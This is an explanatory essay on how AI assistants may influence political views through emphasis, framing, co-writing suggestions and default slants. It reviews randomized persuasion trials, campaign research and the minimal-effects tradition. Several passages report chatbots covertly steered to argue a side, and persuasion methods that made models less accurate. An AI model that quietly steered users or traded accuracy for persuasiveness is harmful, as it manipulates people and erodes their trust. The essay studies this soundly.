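# Agenda-Setting, Framing and Latent Influence by AI Assistants, and What Persuasion Studies Measure

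## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and helps with tasks in ordinary language. People use assistants to look things up, summarize documents and draft letters, usually without asking for political opinions. The assistant still has to choose which facts to put first and which arguments to mention or leave out. Researchers disagree about how much political influence these choices have and how to measure it.

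The worry starts with how widely people use language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants. They probably reach billions of people regularly through chatbots, search engines and writing tools, according to *LLM Civic Discourse*, a research primer. A few companies set the defaults of the most popular ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as an "overridable starting point", which is what the assistant does when neither the user nor the developer of an app has stated a preference. Dozens of people have written parts of OpenAI's rulebook. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise sets out the values Anthropic wants its assistant to have.

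OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), treats emphasis as a form of influence. It forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It also asks for attention to each view in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, which leaves the developer with an editorial decision about what is proportionate. OpenAI concedes that training can teach a model behavior that conflicts with the rules, so some of the resulting emphasis is unintended. The New Republic reports that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in 2026 to treat steering a chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud, but this would not obviously cover a slant that no one intended.

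Skeptics mostly accept that assistants have reach and defaults, but doubt that these have much effect. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, traces their argument to the 1950s and the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, who held that people take their opinions largely from those around them and that the media influence them indirectly. The doctrine of *minimal effects*, which dates from that period, holds that mass media mostly reinforce opinions and seldom change them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that observers had overestimated AI's effect on the outcomes of the 2024 elections. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that political views are hard to shift and that messages must compete for scarce attention. People also discount messages they dislike, and in the experiments that found chatbots persuasive,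 researchers paid participants to talk to them.

Simon is writing mainly about adverts and misinformation that outsiders push at voters, and the point about attention is weaker when the voter has opened the assistant and asked it for help. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that situation more recently in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave people an assistant that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted. Eight weeks of this moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. Velez is also one of the skeptics who wrote *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, in which Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect lasting opinion change at scale to remain difficult. But they acknowledge one risk close to the critics' concern, that states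 that control AI development may embed their preferred narratives in it.

The critics reply that opinion change after an argument is the wrong thing to measure. If an assistant influences people through what it brings up while they draft a letter, a study of chatbots that argue for policies could miss that influence. This "wrong channel" complaint covers several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Defining some terms first makes the claims easier to separate.

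### One letter, several kinds of influence

Suppose a resident asks an assistant for help with a letter to the council about a new development of 120 flats on an old car park.

A *persuasion effect* is the change in a stated opinion caused by a message or conversation meant to argue for a side, measured against people who did not get it. If the resident had asked whether the plan was a good one and the assistant had argued for it, any resulting change of mind would be a persuasion effect. But the resident asked only for a letter, and the assistant's draft opens with traffic and spends half its length on it. *Salience* is how important an issue or consideration is to a person, or how easily it comes to mind. A draft like this could raise the salience of traffic without changing the resident's view of the flats.

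If the resident then starts to count traffic among the town's most pressing problems, that is *agenda-setting*, which means influencing which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about them. *Priming* is a further effect, in which making an issue salient changes the standards by which people judge a leader or a policy. With congestion in mind, the resident judges the mayor by the state of the roads, when last month the standard might have been the schools. This can lower the resident's opinion of the mayor even if the draft never mentions the mayor.

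*Framing* is influence through how a matter is presented, and researchers study its two forms differently. *Equivalence framing* changes the wording but not the facts. For example, "a quarter of the flats will have reduced rents" and "three quarters of the flats will have full market rents" describe the same building. *Emphasis framing* stresses some considerations over others, as when one draft dwells on lorries and parking and another on young families who cannot afford to stay. These drafts carry different information, so a reader persuaded by one may simply have learned something. Emphasis framing can also occur in answers that are accurate and appear balanced. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) point out that an answer can be correct, include both sides and still favor one by giving its arguments more space, an earlier place or a more confident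 tone.

Now suppose the assistant offers to finish the resident's sentences. The resident types "The new flats will" and grey text proposes "bring life back to the high street". Writing with an assistant that suggests the next words or sentences is called *co-writing*. If the suggestions favor the flats more often than they oppose them, and the resident becomes keener on the flats as a result, this is called *latent persuasion*. The term comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which uses it for opinion change that occurs because a model produces some views more often than others. The paper compares suggested text, which makes some views easier to express, to a default option on a form, which makes one choice easier than the rest. However, a tilt spread over many suggestions is much harder to see than a pre-ticked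 box, and it may be unintentional.

The source of a model's slant affects how we should read the evidence. A *steered* model has been instructed or trained to favor a side. An *unsteered* model answers as it does by default, and its *default slant* is the way it leans on a contested question when nobody has told it to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues steered their model hard, through instructions that participants could not see, to find out what was possible. We therefore cannot infer from their result what the resident's ordinary assistant does. Finding that out requires an *audit*, which tests a system's outputs without measuring their effect on people. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan audited eight models and found that all of them leaned socially libertarian and economically left. Their audit did not test whether this lean shifts readers' views.

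### Measuring an influence

Heavy users of assistants differ from other people in age, schooling, politics and much else, so comparing the two groups' opinions reveals little about the assistant's effect. A *randomized experiment* avoids this problem by assigning people at random to either a slanted assistant or a *control group*, which gets an ordinary assistant or none. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions. Random assignment leaves the groups alike apart from chance differences, so if their average answers differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the assistant is the likely cause.

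To compare studies that use different questions, researchers usually report *Cohen's d*:

d = (average in the treated group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose residents rate the housing plan from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the control group averages 4.0 and the group with the slanted assistant averages 4.3, the gap is 0.3 points and d is 0.2.

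That number means little to most people, but it can be converted into a count of people. If opinions follow a bell curve centered on the midpoint of the scale, with half of the residents on each side, the share that crosses the midpoint is Φ(d) − 0.5, where Φ(d) is the part of a standard bell curve below d. That is about 8 people in 100 for d = 0.2 and about 2 in 100 for d = 0.05.

This estimate depends on the assumption about the midpoint. If the average resident starts one standard deviation on the hostile side, the same d of 0.2 moves only about 5 in 100 residents across. Survey answers also fall into a few categories rather than along a smooth curve. Velez and colleagues found effects of 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations for the quiet and the open persuasion, respectively. When they recast one of their three questions as a yes-or-no vote, these effects became 1 and 21 percentage points,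 whereas the bell curve would give about 1 and 14. The conversion is therefore a rough guide, and it is rougher for a single question than for an average of several.

Small effects also need large samples to detect. With 500 people in each of two groups, the standard error of d, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is about 0.06. A study of that size would usually detect an effect of 0.2 but miss one of 0.05. For a four-in-five chance of detecting 0.05, a simple comparison needs more than 6,000 people per group, though fewer will do if the researchers recorded everyone's opinion beforehand and can adjust for it. A modest experiment that reports no effect may therefore have been too small to detect the effects that worry the critics.

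This influence can occur without anyone noticing it. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were balanced. Only 10% of those whose view the model supported said they were not, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. Yet the groups' later opinions differed from the control group's by d = 0.22 and d = 0.19. The researchers could detect these differences by comparing averages, even if no participant could report them.

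The evidence doesn't suggest that unnoticed influence is especially powerful. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people saw the open conversation as far more of an attempt to persuade them than the quiet treatment, and the conversation moved them about ten times as much. Noticing influence does help people defend against it. Simon expects people to discount what they distrust, and the resident can hardly discount a tilt they didn't notice.

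### Three meanings of "the wrong channel"

One claim is that the studies measure the wrong outcome. They measure what people think of a policy, when the effect may be on salience or on choices, such as whether the resident's letter asks for fewer parking spaces or more cheap flats. Researchers could test this with the same random assignment by asking people at the end which problems matter most or, better, by recording what they actually do. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, measured the choices of 336 participants who set US defense spending. Chatbots that framed the issue around particular values changed people's budget choices relative to a neutral chatbot, although some participants whose values clashed with the frame held firmly to their positions. Jakesch and colleagues' work on latent persuasion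 is not evidence for this claim, because it also measured opinions. A skeptic can also fairly ask whether changes in salience lead to changes in behavior, since a resident who thinks more about traffic but votes, writes and spends as before has not been influenced in a way that matters much politically.

Another complaint is that studies measure the wrong exposure, testing open argument in place of incidental help. Addressing it requires an experiment in which people use an assistant for some task and get slanted help, plus a count of how often such occasions arise. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports work of this kind from Yale, where the sociologist Daniel Karell and co-workers found that accurate historical answers from an unsteered chatbot could modestly shift opinions through their framing. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on how often political topics arise. In one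 week in September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and politics, public policy or social issues more broadly in about 5.75%. The relevant figure depends on whether the concern is voting or wider policy questions, such as those raised in a letter about flats. Velez and colleagues' own eight-week trial is the most direct test of incidental exposure so far and favors the skeptics, though their assistant inserted arguments about a single policy rather than tilting the emphasis of all its answers.

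The last claim is that experiments measure persuasion at the *wrong level*. They usually follow one person after one conversation, while the worry is about a population over years. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imagine one model nudging millions of users the same way as it polishes their posts. In their mathematical account, it acts as an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion reaches everyone in the network. A single conversation cannot show whether small shifts add up. They might fade between uses or accumulate. Karell thinks frequent use could compound them, while the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear growth over eight weeks. Users might also pass the shifts on to other people. Rival assistants might push in opposite directions and cancel out, though audits keep finding similar leans across companies.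 Nobody can randomize a whole country's assistants, so the evidence has to come from long follow-ups, comparisons between communities, and models that use measured quantities. If ten million people were exposed and each shifted by d = 0.05 in the same direction, the bell-curve conversion would put 200,000 of them across the midpoint.

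## Randomized trials of persuasion by campaigns and chatbots

Election campaigns provide some of the skeptics' best evidence. Campaigners badly want to change minds, and they can pick at random which voters to contact, so researchers can compare those voters with the ones left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 49 studies of voters in real elections. Forty came from earlier research, and Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine with a national canvassing organization.

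In the earlier studies, contact during the last two months before a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points. The *95% confidence interval*, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is one changed vote for every 800 people contacted, and the upper end of the interval is about one in 175. The new experiments tested doorstep conversations, where voters could hardly miss the message, and nearly all of them also found no effect on which candidate people supported on election day.

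Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain these results, although critics of the older minimal-effects research used to argue that such cancellation hid real influence on individual voters in the total. Canvassers visited people chosen at random, and the other side didn't know who those people were, so it couldn't aim a reply at them.

One exception was ballot measures, where voters decide a policy directly and campaign contact moved the vote by 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). Contact more than two months before a general election also seemed to move votes, by about 2 points, when researchers measured the effect straight away, although the interval just included zero. The few studies that measured again later found no remaining effect. To explain both patterns, Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election people have heard both sides and know each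 candidate's party, so another reminder adds little. Earlier on, or where there is no party label, a campaign can supply a new consideration or make an old one more salient.

This explanation is less reassuring about assistants. A vote for president is about as hard to change as any political opinion. But a resident who asks an assistant for help with a letter about new flats has no party label to rely on and may not have heard the other side, much like a voter deciding on a ballot measure.

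Television-style advertising does slightly better than campaign contact near an election, at least when people watch it. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, run in 29 separate weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants saw current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then answered questions about the candidates. The average campaign advertisement shifted a candidate's favorability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. Voting intentions shifted by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

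Coppock and colleagues checked whether the small average effect concealed large effects in opposite directions, and found little sign that it did. Effects were similarly small for attack and promotional advertisements, in battleground and other states, and among Democrats and Republicans.

### Reaching the voter

Simon and Altay build on results like these, pointing out that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion and that advertising on this scale still has limited effects on voters. To address the objection that a single ad is too little exposure, they cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. Critics who expect the effects of an assistant's nudges to build up over time need to explain why the effects of those ads didn't. One possible explanation is that people recognize ads and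 discount them, but the idea that they would discount an assistant's nudges less is a guess until someone tests it.

Generative AI makes messages cheap to write, but campaigns still have to get people to read them. They must either pay a platform to show a tailored message or get it into a chatbot's answers. When Simon and Altay wrote in mid-2025, no AI company had announced plans to let political parties put messages in its chatbot's answers.

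Simon and Altay are also doubtful about *microtargeting*, the use of personal data to fit a message to a small audience or a single person. In the studies they review, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its generic ones, and targeting on more than a few personal attributes brought diminishing returns. Campaigns often have incomplete data, and many target on a single criterion, such as gender. Simon and Altay also don't expect a warm relationship with an assistant to make much difference. Even couples seldom change each other's political views, and most chose partners who already agreed with them.

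Chatbots' political influence also depends on how many people use them for politics. Simon and Altay cite surveys in which 5% of people used generative AI for the latest news in 2024 and 7% did in 2025. Only 27% trusted it for news and information about politics. These figures probably understate political exposure, because someone who asks for help with a letter to the council wouldn't think of it as getting news. Anthropic reports that about one in 17 US conversations is about politics, policy or social issues. That figure isn't directly comparable because it counts conversations, not people, but it is closer to what the critics have in mind.

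Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat the problem of reach as one of cost. As Simon and Altay quote them, AI can match human persuaders person for person "under ideal conditions of forced exposure", but exposure costs and audience sizes hold it back in practice. The useful quantity here is the cost per persuaded voter:

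cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their vote

In a hypothetical campaign, getting one person to watch an advertisement costs 50 cents and one viewer in 200 changes their vote, so each changed vote costs $100. A chatbot that changes the vote of one person in 50 is four times as persuasive, but if getting each person into the conversation costs $5, each changed vote costs $250.

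This is a good argument that chatbots won't take over campaigning. It is much weaker when applied to the company that runs the assistant, which pays almost nothing extra to reach people who have already opened a conversation. Simon and Altay can't rule out a company slanting its own product, but they expect people to notice "all but the subtlest attempts" and to react badly. The critics worry mainly about the subtlest attempts and about unintended slants.

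### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The largest test of persuasion by chatbots is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for an assigned position. The positions came from a politically balanced list of 707. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

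The most advanced models changed people's views by a large amount by the standards of campaign research. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shifted the average answer by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o shifted it by 8.6 points and the March 2025 release by 11.8. The difference between the two releases probably comes from *post-training*, the adjustments a developer makes after a model's initial training on text. That difference is larger than the gain that the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. We don't know whether OpenAI meant to make the model more persuasive. The increase may have been a by-product of making it more pleasant or more useful, in which case a developer can change its assistant's political influence without trying to.

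The researchers also tested ways to increase persuasiveness. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5, which supports Simon and Altay on microtargeting. Having a second model choose the most persuasive of several draft replies helped more, adding 2.3 points for the open-source models. The most effective instruction they tested was to supply facts and evidence, which beat a plain instruction to be persuasive by 2.3 points.

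Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a model using all of these methods moved people by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 if they had disagreed at the start. These newer results are less reassuring than the argument of Simon and Altay, who took some comfort in the role of facts because a chatbot that persuades with evidence should do better when it argues for something true. Persuading with facts is also connected to emphasis framing, because the chatbot has to choose which facts to supply. An assistant makes the same kind of choice when it drafts a letter, but these trials don't show whether the choice has much effect when nobody is trying to persuade.

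The other large study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual and to fit its case to each person's stated political preferences. Support moved by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points. Talking about policy worked better than talking about personality. Opponents shifted more than supporters, who presumably had less room to move. In the researchers' similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits.

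These effects are measured in points on an opinion scale, not percentage points of the vote. Coppock and colleagues found an effect of 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2% of the scale's length. Lin and colleagues found an average effect of 2 to 3% of their scale. By this rough comparison, a short chat about a presidential candidate shifts opinion about twice as much as an advertisement does.

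The effects on policy issues are much larger, at 9 to 12 points, and much of the difference comes from the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation, which moved them by 6 to 7 points. Participants who had a conversation moved about 3 points more. So it is fairly easy to shift people's views on a policy they may have barely considered, by text or by chat, but not their views of Donald Trump. Kalla and Broockman likewise found larger effects for ballot measures than for general elections.

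Even allowing for that, a chatbot told to argue for a side can persuade people more than a political advertisement does, and it is no longer fair to call the effects in these trials "small". Skeptics have a stronger objection in the experimental setting. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how the effects would carry over to real politics. Outside a study, people can avoid such a chatbot, and they also hear from the other side. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials could take their fee and leave after two turns of conversation but stayed for seven on average, which slightly weakens the objection that researchers pay people to sit through the argument.

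One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original shift of about 9 points remained, or 3 to 4 points. About a third of Lin and colleagues' effect remained after a month, which is a point or less on the candidate scale. Most of the change faded in both trials, but some of it remained, unlike the early campaign effects in Kalla and Broockman's review, which disappeared.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) found that language models and human persuaders were about equally persuasive. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference between them was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't contradict the findings above, because the difference would be the same whether both were highly persuasive or not persuasive at all. Nearly half of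 the participants came from Chen and colleagues' two experiments, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, before either of the large trials appeared. The results also varied a good deal between studies, so the average may not describe any particular chatbot well. Matching a human persuader may still matter, because one model can hold millions of conversations at once.

### How many people a trial needs

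All the chatbots in the trials so far had instructions to argue. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so any effect it has is likely to be smaller and to require a larger study to detect.

Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With two equal groups and the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

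n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors from zero at which a result counts as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to get a significant result four times in five. Detecting d = 0.2 takes 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people per group. Detecting d = 0.05, an effect a quarter of the size, takes 15.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 per group, which is sixteen times as many.

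Effects on votes are even harder to detect. A yes-or-no answer that splits evenly has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so Coppock and colleagues' 0.7-point shift in voting intentions corresponds to a d of 0.014. A simple comparison would need about 80,000 people per group to detect it reliably. Their study, with 34,000 participants, was therefore too small to distinguish a slight effect of advertisements on votes from no effect.

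Adjusting for the opinions people gave beforehand multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the required sample from 6,300 to about 2,300.

### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

The skeptics' best evidence about defaults comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), whose 2026 version reports an experiment that tested both steered and unsteered models. The researchers first had 43 models answer policy questions, and used the answers to pick conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models for each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They then showed 1,523 Americans one proposal on each topic.

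For each proposal, software randomly assigned participants to a condition. Some talked with a model instructed to argue its assigned side. Others talked with one of the same models instructed only to stay on topic and behave naturally, or with a model that presented both sides. In the control condition, participants had no conversation. Participants didn't know which version of the model they had. They chatted for three minutes and then marked Support or Oppose. The researchers analyzed 6,072 answers.

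On average, people moved 3.5 percentage points toward the side the model leaned to. Aldahoul and colleagues compare this with earlier estimates of 0.8 to 2.3 points for the average advertisement in recent US races, though those studies measured votes and this one measured policy views. The 3.5-point average is somewhat artificial because it combines steered and unsteered conversations in proportions the researchers chose. Steered models moved people 10.6 points further than unsteered ones, which had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

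The researchers give the uncertainty around that estimate as an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of an answer in two conditions, here a conservative-leaning and a liberal-leaning model. The odds are the chance of getting the answer divided by the chance of not getting it. A ratio of 1 means no effect. For the unsteered models, the ratio was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17.

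Before collecting the data, the researchers also registered the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, an odds ratio of 1.25 for each direction, or about 1.56 for the comparison between the two. The upper end of the interval is well below 1.56. They stopped recruiting at about 1,500 people instead of the planned maximum of 2,000, because another 500 would almost certainly not have changed the result.

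The registered threshold for a meaningful effect is so high that the experiment's overall effect falls short of it. That effect was an odds ratio of 1.48, or 3.5 points, which the paper describes as larger than an advertisement's. The interval for unsteered models is a better guide. If an odds ratio of 1.48 corresponds to 3.5 points, the interval's upper end of 1.17 corresponds to roughly 1.4. Unsteered models are therefore unlikely to move people by 2 or 3 points in a three-minute chat, but they could still move them by 1 point, which is about what an advertisement achieves.

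The null result still strongly supports skeptics who doubt that a model's slant on a questionnaire shows it is shifting its users' opinions. The steered and unsteered conditions used the same models, topics and pool of people, and differed only in the instructions. The experiment easily detected persuasion when models were instructed to persuade, so inattentive participants or an insensitive questionnaire can't explain the null result. The researchers had also chosen models for their slant, which should have made an effect more likely in the unsteered condition. Excluding participants who typed nothing during the three minutes barely changed the estimate.

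The unsteered models may have had no effect because people heard a slanted case and weren't persuaded, or because there was little slant to hear. The researchers selected models by their answers to survey questions, and a model that picks "support" when forced to choose may still give a balanced account in conversation. The second explanation has some support, because when the same team put 883 questions from real political conversations to several models, a panel of other models judged most of the answers neutral. If there was little slant, the experiment is reassuring about assistants as their developers had set them up, but it provides little evidence about how people would respond to a more slanted default.

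In the steered half of the experiment, the model had a gentle instruction to argue a side. Participants couldn't see it, and the chat looked like an ordinary source of information. The instruction still moved people by more than 10 points relative to the same model without it. People resisted somewhat when the model argued against their own party, the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found. Aldahoul and colleagues hadn't predicted this resistance and want to see it replicated before anyone relies on it.

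*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Its 616 participants in the UK either talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, or only recorded their own views. Some of those who talked with GPT-4o had a version told to hold one of those positions, and others had a version given no position. The version given no position moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, relative to those who only recorded their views (the standard error implies an interval from about 0.1 to 0.64). The version told to hold the "not far enough" position moved people 0.96 points, so the version given no position had more than a third of that effect.

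About 150 people per group were enough to detect this because opinions were so stable. Among people who had no conversation, answers before and after correlated at 0.94, which by the formula above cuts the required sample by almost 90%.

The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Frantzi and colleagues allowed conversations of up to 12 minutes, which averaged about 10, while Aldahoul and colleagues allowed three. They also used an 11-point scale, which can register a small shift in opinion that a choice between Support and Oppose would miss. And they studied one topic, on which the model seems to have leaned clearly one way, while Aldahoul and colleagues averaged over four. But Frantzi and colleagues tested only one model, since retired, and asked one question. People asked about feminism may also say what they think a polite listener would like to hear. An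 unsteered chatbot also shifted opinions modestly in the Yale experiments on historical answers, which makes it less likely that the result is a fluke. The evidence so far suggests that an unsteered assistant usually has little effect on opinions in a short chat, with exceptions when the model leans clearly and the conversation runs longer.

None of these trials was designed to measure the other kinds of influence that the critics describe, such as influence over which issues people consider important (salience). An assistant that keeps bringing up immigration might lead its users to think immigration matters more. But Aldahoul and colleagues gave all participants the same four topics and asked only what they thought of each proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also chose the subject of conversation.

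The trials also recorded stated opinions rather than choices, so their results could overstate or understate influence on behavior. People can mark "Support" without committing to anything, so their stated opinions may change without any change in behavior. Someone may also accept an assistant's suggestion about what to ask for without changing their opinion of the policy.

The effect of repeated use is the hardest open question to answer. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of a single conversation to fade, but they point out that people return to the same assistant, which might renew a small shift before it disappears. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues found no clear increase in effects over time, but its assistant was steered and argued about one policy. A similar trial of an unsteered assistant would probably need to detect effects of d = 0.05 or less, which would require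 following thousands of people per group for months.

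## Surveys of news audiences: from minimal effects to agenda-setting

The doctrine of minimal effects rests heavily on a study of voters in Erie County, Ohio, that Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues conducted during the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. The researchers interviewed the same people repeatedly, a design called a *panel*. Separate monthly polls would have shown only each candidate's total, which can stay the same while many voters switch in opposite directions. Interviewers visited the 600 members of the main panel about once a month from May to November. They re-interviewed three other groups of 600 only once each, to check whether repeated interviews were changing people's answers.

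Few voters changed sides. Joseph Klapper, who did more than anyone to turn such studies into a general theory, gives the figures in *Communication, Mass*, an encyclopedia article from the late 1960s. After months of campaigning, 53% voted exactly as they had said they would in May, before the parties had chosen their candidates. Fewer than 10% had switched sides, and nearly all the rest had changed in smaller ways. Of the 413 panel members who voted, only 4% said that someone in their family had voted differently.

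Klapper counted the steady 53% as people whose views the campaign had reinforced. The panel can't show that, because everyone in Erie County lived through the same campaign, and a voter whom it kept loyal looks the same as one who would have stayed loyal anyway. For the same reason, the small number of converts doesn't prove that the media were weak, since the two parties' efforts could have cancelled each other out. The randomized campaign trials addressed that possibility decades later.

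Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983) also warns against treating the findings as universal, because they come from one place and one election. But a study of Elmira, New York, in 1948 found much the same pattern, with about nine voters reinforced for each one converted, so Erie County wasn't a fluke, at least for presidential races.

### Klapper's synthesis and its caveats

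In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, Klapper (1957) argued that mass media rarely change people by themselves. He argued that they work through other influences, which usually push people toward keeping the opinions they already have. His 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*, made the same core argument and drew on more than 270 studies.

Some of these influences are habits of attention. People mostly choose material they agree with (*selective exposure*), misread material they disagree with (*selective perception*), and forget it sooner (*selective retention*). Klapper once saw prejudiced people take a poster that read "It takes all races to make our city run" to mean that minorities were needed for the menial jobs. Other influences are social. Friends and relatives tend to share a person's views, and breaking with them has consequences. The acquaintances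 people turn to for political guidance, whom researchers called *opinion leaders*, tend to be especially loyal to the group's outlook.

Klapper's theory also predicts when the media will change minds, though later accounts often omit this part. He expected media effects to be direct and strong when the protective influences are missing. His main example was a new issue, on which people have no opinion to defend, their friends have no shared view and opinion leaders aren't yet ready to lead. He guessed that fewer than 2% of Americans knew Fidel Castro's name a few months before Castro took power in Cuba. A year later most Americans had much the same opinion of Castro, and they could hardly have got it from anywhere but the media.

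Consistent with this prediction, Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns move votes on ballot measures more than votes for candidates. Klapper also thought propaganda was very effective when nobody opposed it. He believed this could happen only with views that almost everyone already accepted, since any other view would attract opponents. An assistant's default slant might be an exception, because people can't oppose a slant they haven't noticed.

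Klapper warned in 1957 that the greatest danger in his approach was a tendency to "go overboard in blindly minimizing the effects" of mass communication. He pointed out that the media speak to huge cross-sections of the population every day "with a single voice", which no friend or opinion leader does. *The Effects of Mass Communication* repeats the warning. It also concedes, as Patrick Hazard notes in a review, that the research probably applies only in a "relatively stable social situation" and that long-range effects are hard to study. In the encyclopedia article, Klapper insists that reinforcement is itself an important effect because it strengthens people's resolve and helps them resist the other side's arguments.

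By 1963 Klapper was running social research for CBS, a broadcaster with an obvious interest in findings that television was harmless. That is a reason for some caution, but he wrote the 1957 paper while at Columbia University, and he kept criticizing the field after he moved. In a 1963 address, *Mass Communication Research*, he complained that researchers had spent too long on yes-or-no questions about whether the media cause a particular effect. He wanted them to ask what people use the media for and what results from that use.

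The sociologist Todd Gitlin made a harsher complaint, close to the one critics now make about persuasion studies of chatbots. In *Media Sociology* (1978), he argued that Lazarsfeld's school had defined "effects" so narrowly that surveys were bound to find small ones. The researchers looked for short-run changes in individual attitudes and had no way to detect the power to decide which political activity counts as normal, or which subjects get attention at all. Gitlin also found that Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld had themselves warned, largely in footnotes, against generalizing from short campaigns to the media's longer and less direct effects, which might be much greater.

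Gitlin's criticism shows that the minimal-effects conclusion applied to only one kind of influence, but it leaves open whether other kinds are large. To find out, researchers had to measure a different outcome.

### Chapel Hill, 1968

The political scientist Bernard Cohen had suggested such an outcome in *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963). He wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Cohen thus accepted most of the minimal-effects conclusion but looked for influence elsewhere. He offered this as an observation and did not measure the size of the effect.

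During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw, two journalism professors at the University of North Carolina, compared the issues that worried local voters with the issues in the news those voters received (*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, 1972). They picked names at random from the voter rolls of five Chapel Hill precincts and interviewed 100 people who hadn't definitely decided how to vote, reasoning that they would be the most open to campaign information. Interviewers asked these voters what they were most concerned about "these days" and which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

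Meanwhile, the researchers collected news from the nine sources that an earlier test had found supplied nearly all of the town's political information: four newspapers from nearby Durham and Raleigh, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. Coders sorted both the coverage and the voters' answers into 15 categories, and different coders agreed closely on how to sort the coverage. They also separated major items from minor ones. A television story was major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the first three in the broadcast.

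Nearly half of the major items were about the campaign itself, such as rallies and who was likely to win. Foreign policy made up 10% of major items, law and order 6%, and fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights about 2% each. McCombs and Shaw then correlated the emphasis on these main issues with the voters' concerns. The correlation was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor items, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

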